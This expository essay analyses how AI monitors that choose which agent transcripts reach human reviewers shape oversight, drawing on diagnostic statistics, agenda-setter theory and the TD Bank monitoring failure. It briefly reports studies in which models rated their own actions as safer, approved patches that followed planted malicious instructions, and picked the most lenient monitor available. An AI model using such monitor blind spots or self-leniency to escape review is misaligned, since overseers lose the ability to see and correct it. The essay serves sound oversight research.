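# AI systems that decide what their own overseers get to see

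## What it means to select for an overseer

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when that would reduce the risk of harm. People can read everything a system produces when there is little of it, but on a large scale something has to select what they will read. Increasingly, another AI model makes that selection, and sometimes it is a copy of the model being monitored.

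Suppose a company's AI agents (programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks with software tools) complete 1,000,000 runs in a month. Each run leaves a transcript, the full record of the model's reasoning, its actions and their results. The company's one reviewer can read 1,000 transcripts in that month. The reviewer is the *overseer*, the person or body meant to notice problems and act on them. The *selector* is whatever picks those 1,000. It may be a colleague, a fixed rule ("every run that deleted a file") or an AI model, called a monitor, that reads all the transcripts and flags some of them. *Escalation* means passing a transcript on to the reviewer. The *unreviewed remainder* is the other 999,000 transcripts, which no human looked at.

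The selector in this example has no authority over the agents and cannot shut one down. But the reviewer judges them on 0.1% of the evidence, and the selector chose which 0.1%. *Selection power* is the influence a selector has over the overseer's conclusions through that choice alone. Gaube and colleagues list supporting technology, such as an automated warning system, as an optional part of oversight, but at a million transcripts a month it seems hard to do without.

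### Filtering, ranking, routing, summarizing

A filter passes every transcript that meets some condition and holds back the rest in full. The overseer usually doesn't know how many were held back, unless someone keeps count. For example, a filter that passes only runs with deleted files will hold back every run in which the agent leaked a password but deleted nothing.

When the selector ranks, it puts all million transcripts in order of suspicion and the reviewer reads from the top. The reviewer could in principle see any of them, but has time for only 1,000 a month and never sees the rest. Ranking can also hide a change that a filter would expose. If the agents start to misbehave twice as often, a filter with a fixed threshold will send through roughly twice as many cases, and someone will notice the backlog. With ranking, the reviewer still reads 1,000 transcripts a month, so the workload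 doesn't reveal the increase.

Routing determines which reviewer gets an item. A transcript in which an agent altered a payroll database may go to someone who knows payroll, or to a generalist with forty other transcripts to review that morning. If the generalist misses a problem that the payroll specialist would have recognised, the failure is harder to spot than a missing transcript, because the log shows a completed human review either way.

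Summarizing delivers the item in another form, and hides whatever the summary leaves out. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but consequential errors when the display listed the agent's steps with summaries in between. A redesigned interface, which spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, with no meaningful effect on their accuracy. (Faster and surer, but no more often right, is an awkward combination in an overseer.)

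Working systems tend to combine filtering, ranking, and summarizing. A monitor might score every transcript, drop those below a threshold, sort the rest, and put a one-paragraph summary on top of each.

### What the reviewer can count

Suppose that 200 of the million transcripts are harmful. The *prevalence*, the share of all items that are real problems, is then 0.02%, or one in 5,000. In practice nobody at the company would know this number. Two selectors each fill a queue of 1,000:

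| | Selector A | Selector B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful transcripts in the queue | 180 | 60 |
| Precision (share of escalated items that are real problems) | 18% | 6% |
| Harmful transcripts in the unreviewed remainder | 20 | 140 |
| Recall (share of all real problems that reached the queue) | 90% | 30% |

A reviewer who reads the whole queue and judges every transcript correctly can fill in only the upper two rows, because the lower two depend on the figure of 200, which the reviewer does not have. The reviewer reports 180 harmful runs with Selector A and only 60 with Selector B. The agents behaved identically in both cases, but the worse selector makes them look three times safer. If the company had switched from A to B in June, the chart of harmful runs would have dropped by two thirds, and the company would probably have mistaken the drop for an improvement.

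Reading the queue more closely does not show how many harmful transcripts were missed. The number found equals the number that exist multiplied by recall, and the reviewer knows only the number found. One would expect sixty finds from 67 harmful transcripts at 90% recall, from 200 at 30%, or from 6,000 at 1%. To tell these cases apart, someone has to examine the transcripts outside the queue, for instance by reading a random sample of them.

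Medical statisticians call this problem *verification bias*, the error that arises when people check only the selected items, so the selector's misses are never counted. A simulation study, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, gives prostate cancer as the typical example. Doctors recommend a biopsy, the definitive test, only to men whose blood level of a certain protein exceeds a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so they have little information on how many men below the threshold have cancer. Formulas for correcting the bias exist, but in the study they were inadequate when there were few false negatives (real cases that the test missed). This is a problem for good selectors, which also miss few cases. Selector A, for example, leaves 20 harmful transcripts among 999,000.

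*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking only the positive cases inflates a test's sensitivity, which is the medical word for recall. In the transcript example, if the company counts as harmful only the transcripts its reviewer confirmed as harmful, Selector A caught 180 out of 180 and Selector B caught 60 out of 60, so both have a recall of 100%.

Careful people make this mistake too, even in studies meant to measure how accurate a medical test is. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 such studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had a verification bias that their authors had not recognised, and a later review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies.

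Machine learning has a closely related problem, called selective labels. A "label" is the recorded right answer for an item, and labels are *selective* when an earlier decision determined which items got one. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to return for trial only if the judge released the defendant. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a lender that wanted to compare an AI system with its human loan officers. The lender could check whether the borrower had repaid when the AI system rejected a loan that an officer had approved, but it had no repayment record when the AI system approved a loan that an officer had rejected, because that loan was never made. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024)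 lists research on the same problem in medical testing, policing, hiring, financial auditing and content moderation.

Selective labels can make it hard to replace a bad selector with a good one. Suppose the company has been using Selector B and now tests Selector A against the reviewer's past verdicts, which cover only B's queue. At least 120 of A's 180 finds have no verdict, and if the company treats "never confirmed" as "harmless", those finds will count against A as false alarms.

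Training a model on selective labels can do more damage than that. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from a heart tracing which patients would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. Only patients whom doctors had chosen for an invasive test had labels. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients. They scored 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing, at predicting which untested patients would have a serious cardiac event within 30 days.

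Schubert and colleagues' explanation is that doctors send a patient with a normal-looking tracing for the test only when something else alarms them, such as symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal tracing can therefore go together with disease, and a model that sees only the tracing learns to treat a normal one as a sign of danger. The two scores measure different outcomes, so the size of the drop deserves some caution. But models trained only on the kinds of heart attack that show up on a tracing held up much better among untested patients, at 0.680 to 0.709, which fits the explanation. The heart study is not direct evidence about monitors, but a monitor trained on past escalations is in a similar position, because people escalate things partly on information that the monitor never gets.

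### Why a selector misses things

Selector B missed 140 harmful transcripts. These may have been ordinary mistakes, made because a transcript was long, the harmful step was one line in the middle, or the threshold was slightly too high. Different selectors make such mistakes on different transcripts, so a second selector will catch most of them. If two selectors each miss 10% of the harmful transcripts, and do so independently, both will miss about 1% of them, or 2 out of 200.

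The word "independently" matters there, because a selector may share a blind spot with the system it watches or with another selector. If an agent deletes a customer's records because its underlying model mistakes them for temporary files, another copy of that model may well make the same mistake when it reads the transcript.

Several groups have measured how much language models' mistakes overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. The overlap was greater between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. It also found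 that AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them, even after controlling for those models' accuracy.

More recent models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their formula for the effective number of judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With three judges and a correlation of 0.56, the effective number is 1.4.

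Buying a better selector, or one from another vendor, may therefore help less than hoped. Hossain and colleagues found far less overlap between leading models and small open-weight ones (a correlation of 0.07), so a weaker second model can add more independent evidence than a strong one. Adding weaker models doesn't necessarily improve the verdicts, however: a mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three leading models alone. None of these experiments had models screen transcripts for harm, so the exact figures probably won't carry over, but some overlap probably will.

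A model can also be too lenient when judging its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions, and varied only how the actions were presented. The models tended to rate an action as safer when it appeared in their own earlier turn of the conversation than when a user presented it in a fresh conversation. In one setting, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve a code patch in which the model had followed a planted malicious instruction. Merely stating that the model had written the code had little effect. Khullar and colleagues note that the result resembles what people fear from AI systems that deliberately cover for each other, although these models had no such plan.

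The remaining selectors stand to gain or lose by what the overseer concludes. A familiar human example is a manager who decides which complaints the board will read. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when models could choose their monitor, most chose the most lenient one available.

Plain error and shared blind spots can keep a transcript from a reviewer without any bad intent. The third cause is a selector with a stake in what the reviewer sees. It would be unwise to wait for signs of intent before investigating that possibility, especially since the reviewer can't tell the three causes apart when a transcript never arrives. A more accurate selector reduces plain error, and a dissimilar one helps with a shared blind spot, but a selector with a stake in the outcome should not be doing the choosing.

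### The alternative to selection

Still, the reviewer is much better off with Selector B than with no selector. A random draw of 1,000 transcripts would contain 0.2 harmful ones on average, and in about four months out of five it would contain none. Even Selector B, the bad one, finds 300 times as many as chance would. Without it, nearly every harmful run would go unreviewed by a human.

The company could hire 1,000 reviewers to read everything. That would be expensive, and *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) notes that agents lose much of their practical value if people have to review every action. It might not be safer either, because reviewers tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is fully reliable for the first 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, to a minimum of 20%. When a guard program sent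 this reviewer all 125 proposed agent actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64%, 42% did. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, as Turan acknowledges, and no people took part. But the assumption is reasonable, because people who supervise coding agents do experience approval fatigue.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend selection as a safeguard. They would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and keep human review for irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact ones.

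### Oversight on paper

In the same report, Reid and colleagues explain why the question has become pressing. They use "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents act faster, and in greater numbers, than their overseers can follow. Scrutiny then becomes less thorough while the procedure stays in place, and this can go on for a long time before any particular failure is missed. One of the mechanisms they name is *automation bias*, the tendency of people to accept what an automated system suggests without checking it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds anchoring, in which people agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

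Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call the end state "fictional human oversight", in which a human reviewer is present but lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to judge independently. They warn against taking comfort from a high approval rate. A reviewer may approve most outputs unchanged because the system is very good or because the review is a formality, and the rate alone does not distinguish the two.

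These are mostly arguments and frameworks, and there is less evidence from real workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that empirical work on overseeing AI consists largely of controlled studies with artificial tasks. One experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), does show that people can feel more in control than they are. In it, 36 people supervised agents at work. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. The number of defects they caught varied a good deal from task to task, but their confidence hardly changed.

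Those participants could at least see the agent's work. Similarly, a reviewer who resists automation bias can test a risk score at the top of a transcript by reading on. But leaving a transcript out of the queue also suggests that nothing in it is worth reading, and the reviewer accepts 999,000 of these suggestions a month without seeing the transcripts. A reviewer working through Selector B's queue could have ample time, expertise and full authority to stop the agents, and would still miss 140 of the 200 cases that matter.

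## Agenda setters in votes and committees

Political scientists studied this kind of power long before AI systems had it. Their cases are mostly votes in which one person or group, the *agenda setter*, decides what everyone else may vote on. Selecting options for a vote differs from selecting evidence, as a monitor does, but it is easier to study because researchers can often estimate what the voters wanted and compare it with the result.

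### One offer, take it or leave it

The standard model comes from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). Suppose a town votes on a school budget from 0 to 100. The deciding voter's ideal budget is 50, and they dislike a budget more the further it is from 50 in either direction. If the vote fails, the budget drops to 20, a fallback that the law sets in advance. The school superintendent wants as much money as possible and may put a single figure on the ballot.

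The voter can only choose between the superintendent's proposal and 20, the budget if the vote fails. The voter's ideal is 50, so any budget between 20 and 80 is closer to it than 20 is, and the superintendent can ask for just under 80. The voter would rather have a lower budget, such as 50 or 60, but the ballot doesn't offer one. The town ends up with a budget almost as far above the voter's ideal as 20 is below it.

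In general, if the ideal is v and the fallback q lies below it, the superintendent can get up to 2v − q. With an ideal of 50:

| Fallback | The superintendent can get up to |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 |
| 40 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 |

If the fallback is already above 50, say 65, the voter will accept nothing higher and the superintendent does best to leave it alone.

Nobody in this model lies or hides anything. The superintendent's power comes from the sole right to propose, and the fallback determines how much that right is worth. Romer and Rosenthal point out some odd consequences. Voters can be better off if the superintendent may levy some tax without asking them, because a "no" vote then no longer means having no schools. A highway department that wants to replace a bridge can get more money for the new one the worse the old one is, although a cost-benefit analysis would recommend the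 same new bridge either way. (If the old bridge is bad enough, the voters approve a sum that every one of them thinks too high.)

They also had doubts about zero-base budgeting, a reform then before the US Congress that was meant to eliminate outdated federal programmes by making every programme justify its whole budget from scratch every five years. When the fallback is no funding, any agency whose work Congress can't do without gains power, particularly if the extra reviews overwhelm the committees and make them lax.

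A setter does at least get the town to a decision. Under open majority voting, every proposal can lose to some other proposal, so the voting may never settle.

### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon's school districts came close to a natural experiment. The law let each district spend a certain amount without asking its voters, based on its 1916 spending plus 6% a year. More than fifty years later, this fallback was comfortable in some districts and zero in many others, and superintendents could not change it.

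Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed budget votes in 111 districts for the school year 1971–72. They estimated that a district needed a fallback of about $211 per pupil to keep its schools open. Proposals were 14.3% higher in districts just below that line than in districts just above it. The model predicts a difference in this direction, but the estimate of its size is imprecise (roughly 4% to 25%). Some Oregon districts did close their schools for several months because no budget had passed.

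State aid that voters overlooked had a larger effect. The state gave districts an average of $229 per pupil whatever the result of the vote, but voters behaved as if this money did not exist. Ladha and colleagues estimate that the aid therefore raised proposed spending by about 30%, with no reduction in local taxes. Overlooking the aid also made the fallback look worse than it was, since nearly every district would have been above the $211 line if voters had counted it. No superintendent had to conceal anything for this to happen, because voters didn't think of the aid.

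The model's other predictions were less accurate. A superintendent who lost a vote could try again, and the model suggested that each new proposal would be lower than the last. Of the 42 districts that lost their first vote, 16 proposed the same amount again and three proposed more. All 42 had passed a budget by the fourth vote. Ladha and colleagues suspect that more parents voted as closure approached, and that some opponents changed their minds.

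Later studies found the effect mainly in large districts. *Political Markets, Property-Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (1996) covers Oregon votes from 1981 to 1986. Large districts used low fallbacks and the implicit threat of closure to get more spending than the median voter wanted (half the other voters want more than the median voter, and half want less). *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992) reports something similar for 544 districts in New York State, where small districts' proposals stayed closer to the median voter's wishes. Perhaps people in a small district find it easier to learn what else the superintendent could have proposed. McCarty and Poole applied a version of the model to bargaining between US presidents and Congress. They found strong evidence for its basic structure but rejected several of its predictions.

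In 1987 Oregon changed the fallback so that, for the next few years, a district whose voters rejected a budget kept at least the previous year's. Districts still decided what went on the ballot, but Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this "safety net" sharply limited the setters' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening something worse.

### The order of the questions

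When there are many options, an agenda setter can get a preferred outcome without relying on a bad fallback. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, tried this on their own flying club, which had to choose a fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, about which members disagreed strongly. Plott and Levine split the decision into a series of questions, each of which eliminated some of the remaining fleets. They arranged the questions so that a fleet they liked would survive, and the club chose that fleet.

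For example, in a hypothetical club of nine, four members prefer small planes, then a mixed fleet, then large planes. Three have the opposite order, and the other two prefer a mixed fleet, then large planes, then small planes. In head-to-head votes, a mixed fleet would beat small planes by 5 to 4 and large planes by 6 to 3.

The chair can change which fleet the members choose by opening with one neutral-sounding question rather than another. Suppose members vote for whichever side contains their favourite. If the chair first asks, "Do we want one kind of plane, or a mixture?", "one kind" wins 7 to 2, and large planes then beat small ones 5 to 4. If the chair first asks, "Only small planes, or at least some large ones?", "at least some large ones" wins 5 to 4, and the mixed fleet then beats an all-large one 6 to 3.

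The real club's vote proves little by itself, since the members might have picked the same fleet under any agenda. Plott and Levine therefore tested the idea in the laboratory. They paid volunteers different amounts depending on which option their group chose, so they knew what each volunteer wanted. Groups with the same preferences but different agendas made different choices, mostly the ones the agendas were designed to produce. Plott and Levine concluded that controlling the agenda appeared to be enough to control the decision "within a range of circumstances", though they did not yet know the limits of that range.

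Voters' foresight seems to be one limit on a setter's power. In the invented club, a member who knows what the others want can see that if "one kind" wins, the club will end up with large planes. Six of the nine members prefer a mixture to large planes, and if all six foresee this outcome, they will vote for the mixture at the start. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) describes a considerable literature in which such strategic voting greatly reduces a setter's power. But that literature assumed one special type of agenda. When the setter can use any type that parliamentary practice allows, the setter has more influence, even if everyone votes strategically. Voters also can't look ahead unless they know which questions are still to come.

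### What never comes up

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that anyone who studies only who wins votes will miss much of how power works. People also have power if they can keep a question from coming up, for instance by shaping the rules and values that determine what counts as a proper issue. One of their examples is a professor who resolves to attack a university policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing. Whether the professor fears looking disloyal or expects to be alone, the minutes will show no dispute. Political scientists now call such cases *non-decisions*.

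Critics replied that nobody can observe a decision that didn't happen, and that a determined researcher could find suppressed issues anywhere. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson addressed this problem by comparing cities. East Chicago and Gary, neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, both had very dirty air, but East Chicago passed pollution controls in 1949 and Gary only in 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to U.S. Steel, which dominated Gary's economy, even though the company had done little openly to oppose controls. Two cities can differ in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

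In a larger comparison, *Party Power or Preferences*, Cox, Kousser and McCubbins looked at American state legislatures where the majority party formally controlled the agenda and others where it did not. With agenda control, fewer bills passed against the wishes of most of the majority party, and more passed against the wishes of most of the minority. But the difference was modest, because the minority did badly under both arrangements.

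A monitor that works from a list of things to flag can easily produce non-decisions by accident. If nobody thought to list agents that overstate how much testing they did, no case will reach the queue for that reason and the monthly report will have no row for them, even though nobody decided to ignore the problem. A second company with a different list might notice it, much as East Chicago's early law made people wonder about Gary.

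### Whether silence gives the selector away

There is an argument that a selector can't mislead much when it chooses facts instead of options. Suppose a seller knows the quality of a product, which is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The seller wants the buyer to think the quality is high, and can either show a certificate with the true number or stay silent, but cannot forge a certificate.

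If the buyer took silence to mean average quality, 3, then sellers with a 4 or a 5 would show their certificates. The silent sellers would then have a 1, 2 or 3, averaging 2, so the seller with a 3 would do better by showing the certificate. The remaining silent sellers would average 1.5, so the seller with a 2 would show a certificate too. Only a seller with a 1 gains nothing by showing a certificate, so the buyer can take silence to mean a 1. Economists call this *unravelling*. Sanford Grossman and Milgrom worked it out in separate articles in 1981. In Milgrom's article, *Good News and Bad News*, buyers expect that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to the product.

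If this always worked, it would make selection nearly harmless, because a sceptical overseer could infer whatever the selector left out. But it rests on several premises:

- The buyer knows that the seller has the information, and notices when it is missing.
- The seller can prove the truth at no cost, and cannot fake it.
- The buyer knows in which direction the seller would like to push.
- The buyer draws the sceptical conclusion, and the seller expects this.

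If the buyer doesn't know whether the seller has a certificate, some sellers can still hide bad results, even from a buyer who reasons perfectly. Suppose that half of all sellers never had their product tested and have no certificate to show. The buyer can't tell them from sellers who are hiding one. The buyer's best guess about a silent seller's product is now about 2.6, so tested sellers with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, and only those with a 3 or more show their certificates.

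Most of the transcripts a monitor withholds are likewise harmless. In the earlier example, only 140 of the 999,000 transcripts that Selector B held back were harmful, so a reviewer who assumed the worst about each one would be wrong more than 99.9% of the time.

People are also less sceptical than the argument requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, ran a laboratory game much like the seller's. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, and a receiver then guessed it. Receivers earned more for an accurate guess, and senders earned more for a high one. Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when the sender said nothing. On average, senders predicted this correctly, and how much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to believe.

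Receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback on what the hidden numbers had been. An overseer who never checks any of the unreviewed items is in the same position. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* explains that the inference is harder when there are several things to reveal or withhold, because the receiver must then work out what the disclosure of these particular facts implies. A judge who reads a clerk's summary of a case has the same problem and must consider far more possibilities than five numbers.

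Perfect scepticism does not protect an overseer if the selector can choose which test to run. Economists illustrate this with a prosecutor and a judge. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge knows this, and convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. The prosecutor wants convictions and must report every result honestly, but designs the investigation. The design that produces the most convictions incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each incriminated defendant is then 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, twice the number who are guilty, despite knowing exactly how the investigation works and making no error of reasoning.

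### How much of this applies to an overseer

These results apply only when the setter has preferences, and a monitor that misses transcripts by mistake has none. A setter that wanted the agents to look safe would do more damage with the same number of misses, because it would leave out the transcripts most likely to change the reviewer's mind. The setter can also be the team that wants to launch the agents, if that team sets the monitor's threshold. A model that judges copies of itself may be lenient enough to produce much the same result.

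An agenda setter's power also depends on the overseer being unable to choose anything outside the offer. Oregon's voters could not write in a budget of their own. The company's reviewer may open any of the million transcripts, but in practice this right is of little use without some idea of where to look, since only one transcript in 5,000 is harmful. With a good search tool and a few free hours a week, the reviewer can realistically look beyond what the AI system offers.

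The model fits more closely when an AI agent asks for approval. Suppose an agent has prepared one plan for moving a customer database, and the old server shuts down on Friday. The manager can approve the plan or lose the database. A month earlier the manager might have sent the same plan back, but now almost any plan is better than the alternative. The agent need not have arranged this or have any preference about it. Keeping the old server running for another month would let the manager reject the plan without losing the database, much as the safety net gave Oregon's voters a tolerable alternative to approval.

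Whoever selects evidence may in one respect be more powerful than Romer and Rosenthal's setter. Their voter knows from the start that the ideal is 50 and the fallback is 20. An overseer has to judge both from the material it receives, so whoever selects that material can shift those judgments. Ladha and colleagues estimate that in Oregon, voters' overlooking state aid raised proposals about twice as much as a fallback just too low to run the schools.

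### Remedies and their limits

The right to amend a proposal may not remove the proposer's advantage if the proposer can make further changes afterward. The superintendent would lose that advantage if the town could change 79 to 50 before voting. But committees in the US Congress keep their influence even though other members can amend their bills. *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* attributes this to the conference that reconciles the House and Senate versions of a bill. Committee members sit in the conference and can adjust the bill after everyone else has finished, and the other members defer to them earlier because they know this. An overseer's right to ask for different transcripts has a similar weakness if the request goes back to the same monitor.

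Saying no and waiting for a better offer can make things worse. Suppose three voters and a setter are dividing 100, and the setter, who has no vote, can keep making proposals. Each proposal that passes becomes the new default:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Setter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| After the first vote | 31 | 31 | 0 | 38 |
| After the second vote | 32 | 0 | 1 | 67 |
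| After the third vote | 0 | 1 | 2 | 97 |

Two of the three voters gain each time, so every proposal passes. These voters look only one step ahead, but *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that far-sighted voters do no better. In its model, the setter gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the default, even though she cannot make binding promises about later proposals. The result requires a rich set of possible policies, such as all the ways to divide a sum. Choosing a single budget figure doesn't meet this requirement, because nothing can beat 50 once 50 is the default.

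Competition between proposers should help more. If a taxpayers' group could put its own figure on the ballot, the superintendent could no longer ask for 79. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition would bring the outcome back to the median voter's ideal or leave the setter with some power. For competition between monitors to help, they also have to make different mistakes, and the experiment by Hossain and colleagues suggests that leading models often make the same ones. If both monitors send their finds to the same reviewer, someone has to decide whose finds come first, and that person becomes an agenda setter too.

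An overseer can also make it a policy to treat missing information as bad news. This works when every item is supposed to include that information. If each transcript comes with a form for recording whether the agent touched customer data, the reviewer can count a blank as a yes, and whoever fills in the form soon learns to answer. The policy does not help with transcripts that never arrive, because the reviewer has no form to check for blanks.

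## Bank and security alerts that nobody reviewed

Bank regulators depended on automated selection long before AI companies did. A large American bank must by law report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The bank processes billions of transactions a year, too many for people to read, so software goes through them first.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2024), which sets out the criminal charges against TD Bank's US parent company, describes how transaction monitoring works. Software checks transactions against *scenarios*, rules that each detect one pattern, such as large cash deposits by a business. If a customer's transactions exceed a scenario's thresholds, the software generates an alert. An analyst reviews the alert and either closes or escalates it. An escalated case may lead to a suspicious activity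 report to FinCEN.

Suppose a bank's software flags every business that deposits more than $50,000 in cash in a week, and a manager raises the threshold to $100,000. The analysts now get fewer alerts and can clear their backlog. Precision, the share of alerts that lead to reports, will probably rise too. But a business that launders $80,000 a week no longer triggers an alert. The compliance officer and the regulator can learn about it only from a source outside the software, such as the police or a cashier who reports an odd customer by hand.

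### What TD Bank left out

TD Bank is the tenth largest bank in the United States. From about 2011, its software monitored few cheques, no transfers between accounts at the bank, and no domestic payments on ACH, the network that carries wages, bills and many app payments. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, 92% of transactions went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024, a total of 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion.

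The 92% is a share of the number of transactions. By value, the share was 74%. This difference is easy to miss in the IRS press release *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), which puts the 92% next to the $18.3 trillion. Neither figure measures the share of money laundering that went unmonitored, because the omitted transactions were a mix of lower and higher risk, and most payments for wages and electricity bills are presumably legitimate.

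FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) traces the gap to 2008, when the bank installed a vendor's off-the-shelf scenarios without considering whether they suited its products. (TD Bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements, but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings.) In 2012 a senior manager rejected employees' proposal for a scenario to cover domestic ACH payments. An internal assessment in 2017 stated that the bank had no such monitoring. Later assessments listed ACH payments as covered, although only international ones were, and the bank never tested which types of transaction the software covered.

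The bank also nominally monitored Zelle, a payment app through which customers moved over $75 billion to other people. In 2020 it added Zelle to two scenarios meant for wire transfers. One flagged personal accounts with more than $10,000 in deposits over five days, but Zelle capped personal activity at $10,000 over thirty days. The other started at $9,000 in transfers over five days, nearly the full thirty-day limit. In 2021 executives accurately told the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, that they had "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle, but these thresholds made the monitoring almost worthless.

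### The price of an alert

Each alert takes an analyst's time, so setting the threshold for alerts is also a decision about staffing. TD Bank expected every department to keep its budget flat from year to year. In 2018 its US anti-money-laundering programme had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts. The bank spent less on the programme in 2021 than in 2018, while profits rose by about 26%.

Under those conditions, catching more crime made a manager's figures look worse. FinCEN describes a review of the scenarios for cash machine withdrawals, which used an outdated list of high-risk countries. Adding all the missing countries would have increased monthly alerts by more than 250%. Management approved only changes to its high-risk country scenarios that would not increase the number of alerts, so staff could remove countries from the list but not add any. Employees proposed six new scenarios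 between 2017 and 2021, and the bank implemented none of them in that time.

The managers were right that false alarms do harm. In 2019 a consultant told TD Bank that outdated settings were producing so many alerts that staff couldn't concentrate on high-risk customers. But when the bank cut false alarms, it mostly didn't check what else disappeared with them.

### Ignored alerts and missing alerts

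Da Ying Sze's money laundering network moved about $474 million through TD Bank between 2018 and early 2021, much of it as cash carried into branches. The bank had many warnings. One branch employee told the compliance department, "EVERY DAY CUSTOMER DEPOSIT A LOT OF CASH." Throughout 2020, the officer in charge of US anti-laundering compliance received regular reports in which the network's companies stood out. The February report singled out two of them for buying $8.5 million in official bank cheques, nearly all with cash.

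The officer was the only recipient of these reports, but she told prosecutors that she had not read them carefully because she assumed other executives were getting them too. Meanwhile, the team that handled warnings from branches was understaffed, and it told several branches to stop sending further warnings about customers it already knew about. Some branch employees took this to mean that the bank was comfortable with the activity.

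In 2021 another network, posing as a jewellery business, began depositing cash at the bank. The network put more than $122 million into one account, and the software generated no alerts on it. The bank had switched off its scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses in about 2011, supposedly to recalibrate them, and left them off until late 2022. The U.S. Department of Justice calculates that one of these scenarios would have generated about 161 alerts on the account, and another 271 on accounts that Sze's network controlled. Branch employees sent two warnings by hand, but the bank filed no suspicious activity report until the police raised the matter in April 2022.

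An investigator can reconstruct what happened to an ignored warning. The February 2020 report has a date and a recipient, and someone can ask her what she did with it. The 161 alerts were never generated, so someone could count them only by applying a discontinued rule to old deposits. More analysts, or more careful ones, would have helped with the reports on Sze's network but could not have reviewed alerts that did not exist. Missing alerts also keep the backlog shorter, which makes the bank look efficient and removes a sign of trouble that somebody might eventually notice.

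### How the gap came to light

Some employees had known for years that the software skipped ACH payments and cheques. The full size of the gap became clear in the summer of 2023, when the bank, preparing to replace the software, compared what the old and new systems would cover. In effect, it ran a second selector over the same transactions. One presentation put the difference at $220 billion a month.

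Executives received at least four such presentations between August 2023 and February 2024. FinCEN found that they neither told regulators nor introduced temporary controls, and that the bank began to act only after a regulator learned of the gap. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024) adds that the bank failed to mention the gap to the prosecutors who were already investigating the bank. So the comparison worked as a check, but executives ignored its result, as earlier warnings had been ignored at lower levels.

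TD Bank and its parent company pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay the Justice Department about $1.89 billion. The OCC (2024) imposed a $450 million penalty and barred the bank from growing beyond its existing size. The combined total for all the agencies was $3.1 billion (*TD Bank agrees to pay $3.1 billion to resolve AML allegations*, ABA Banking Journal, 2024).

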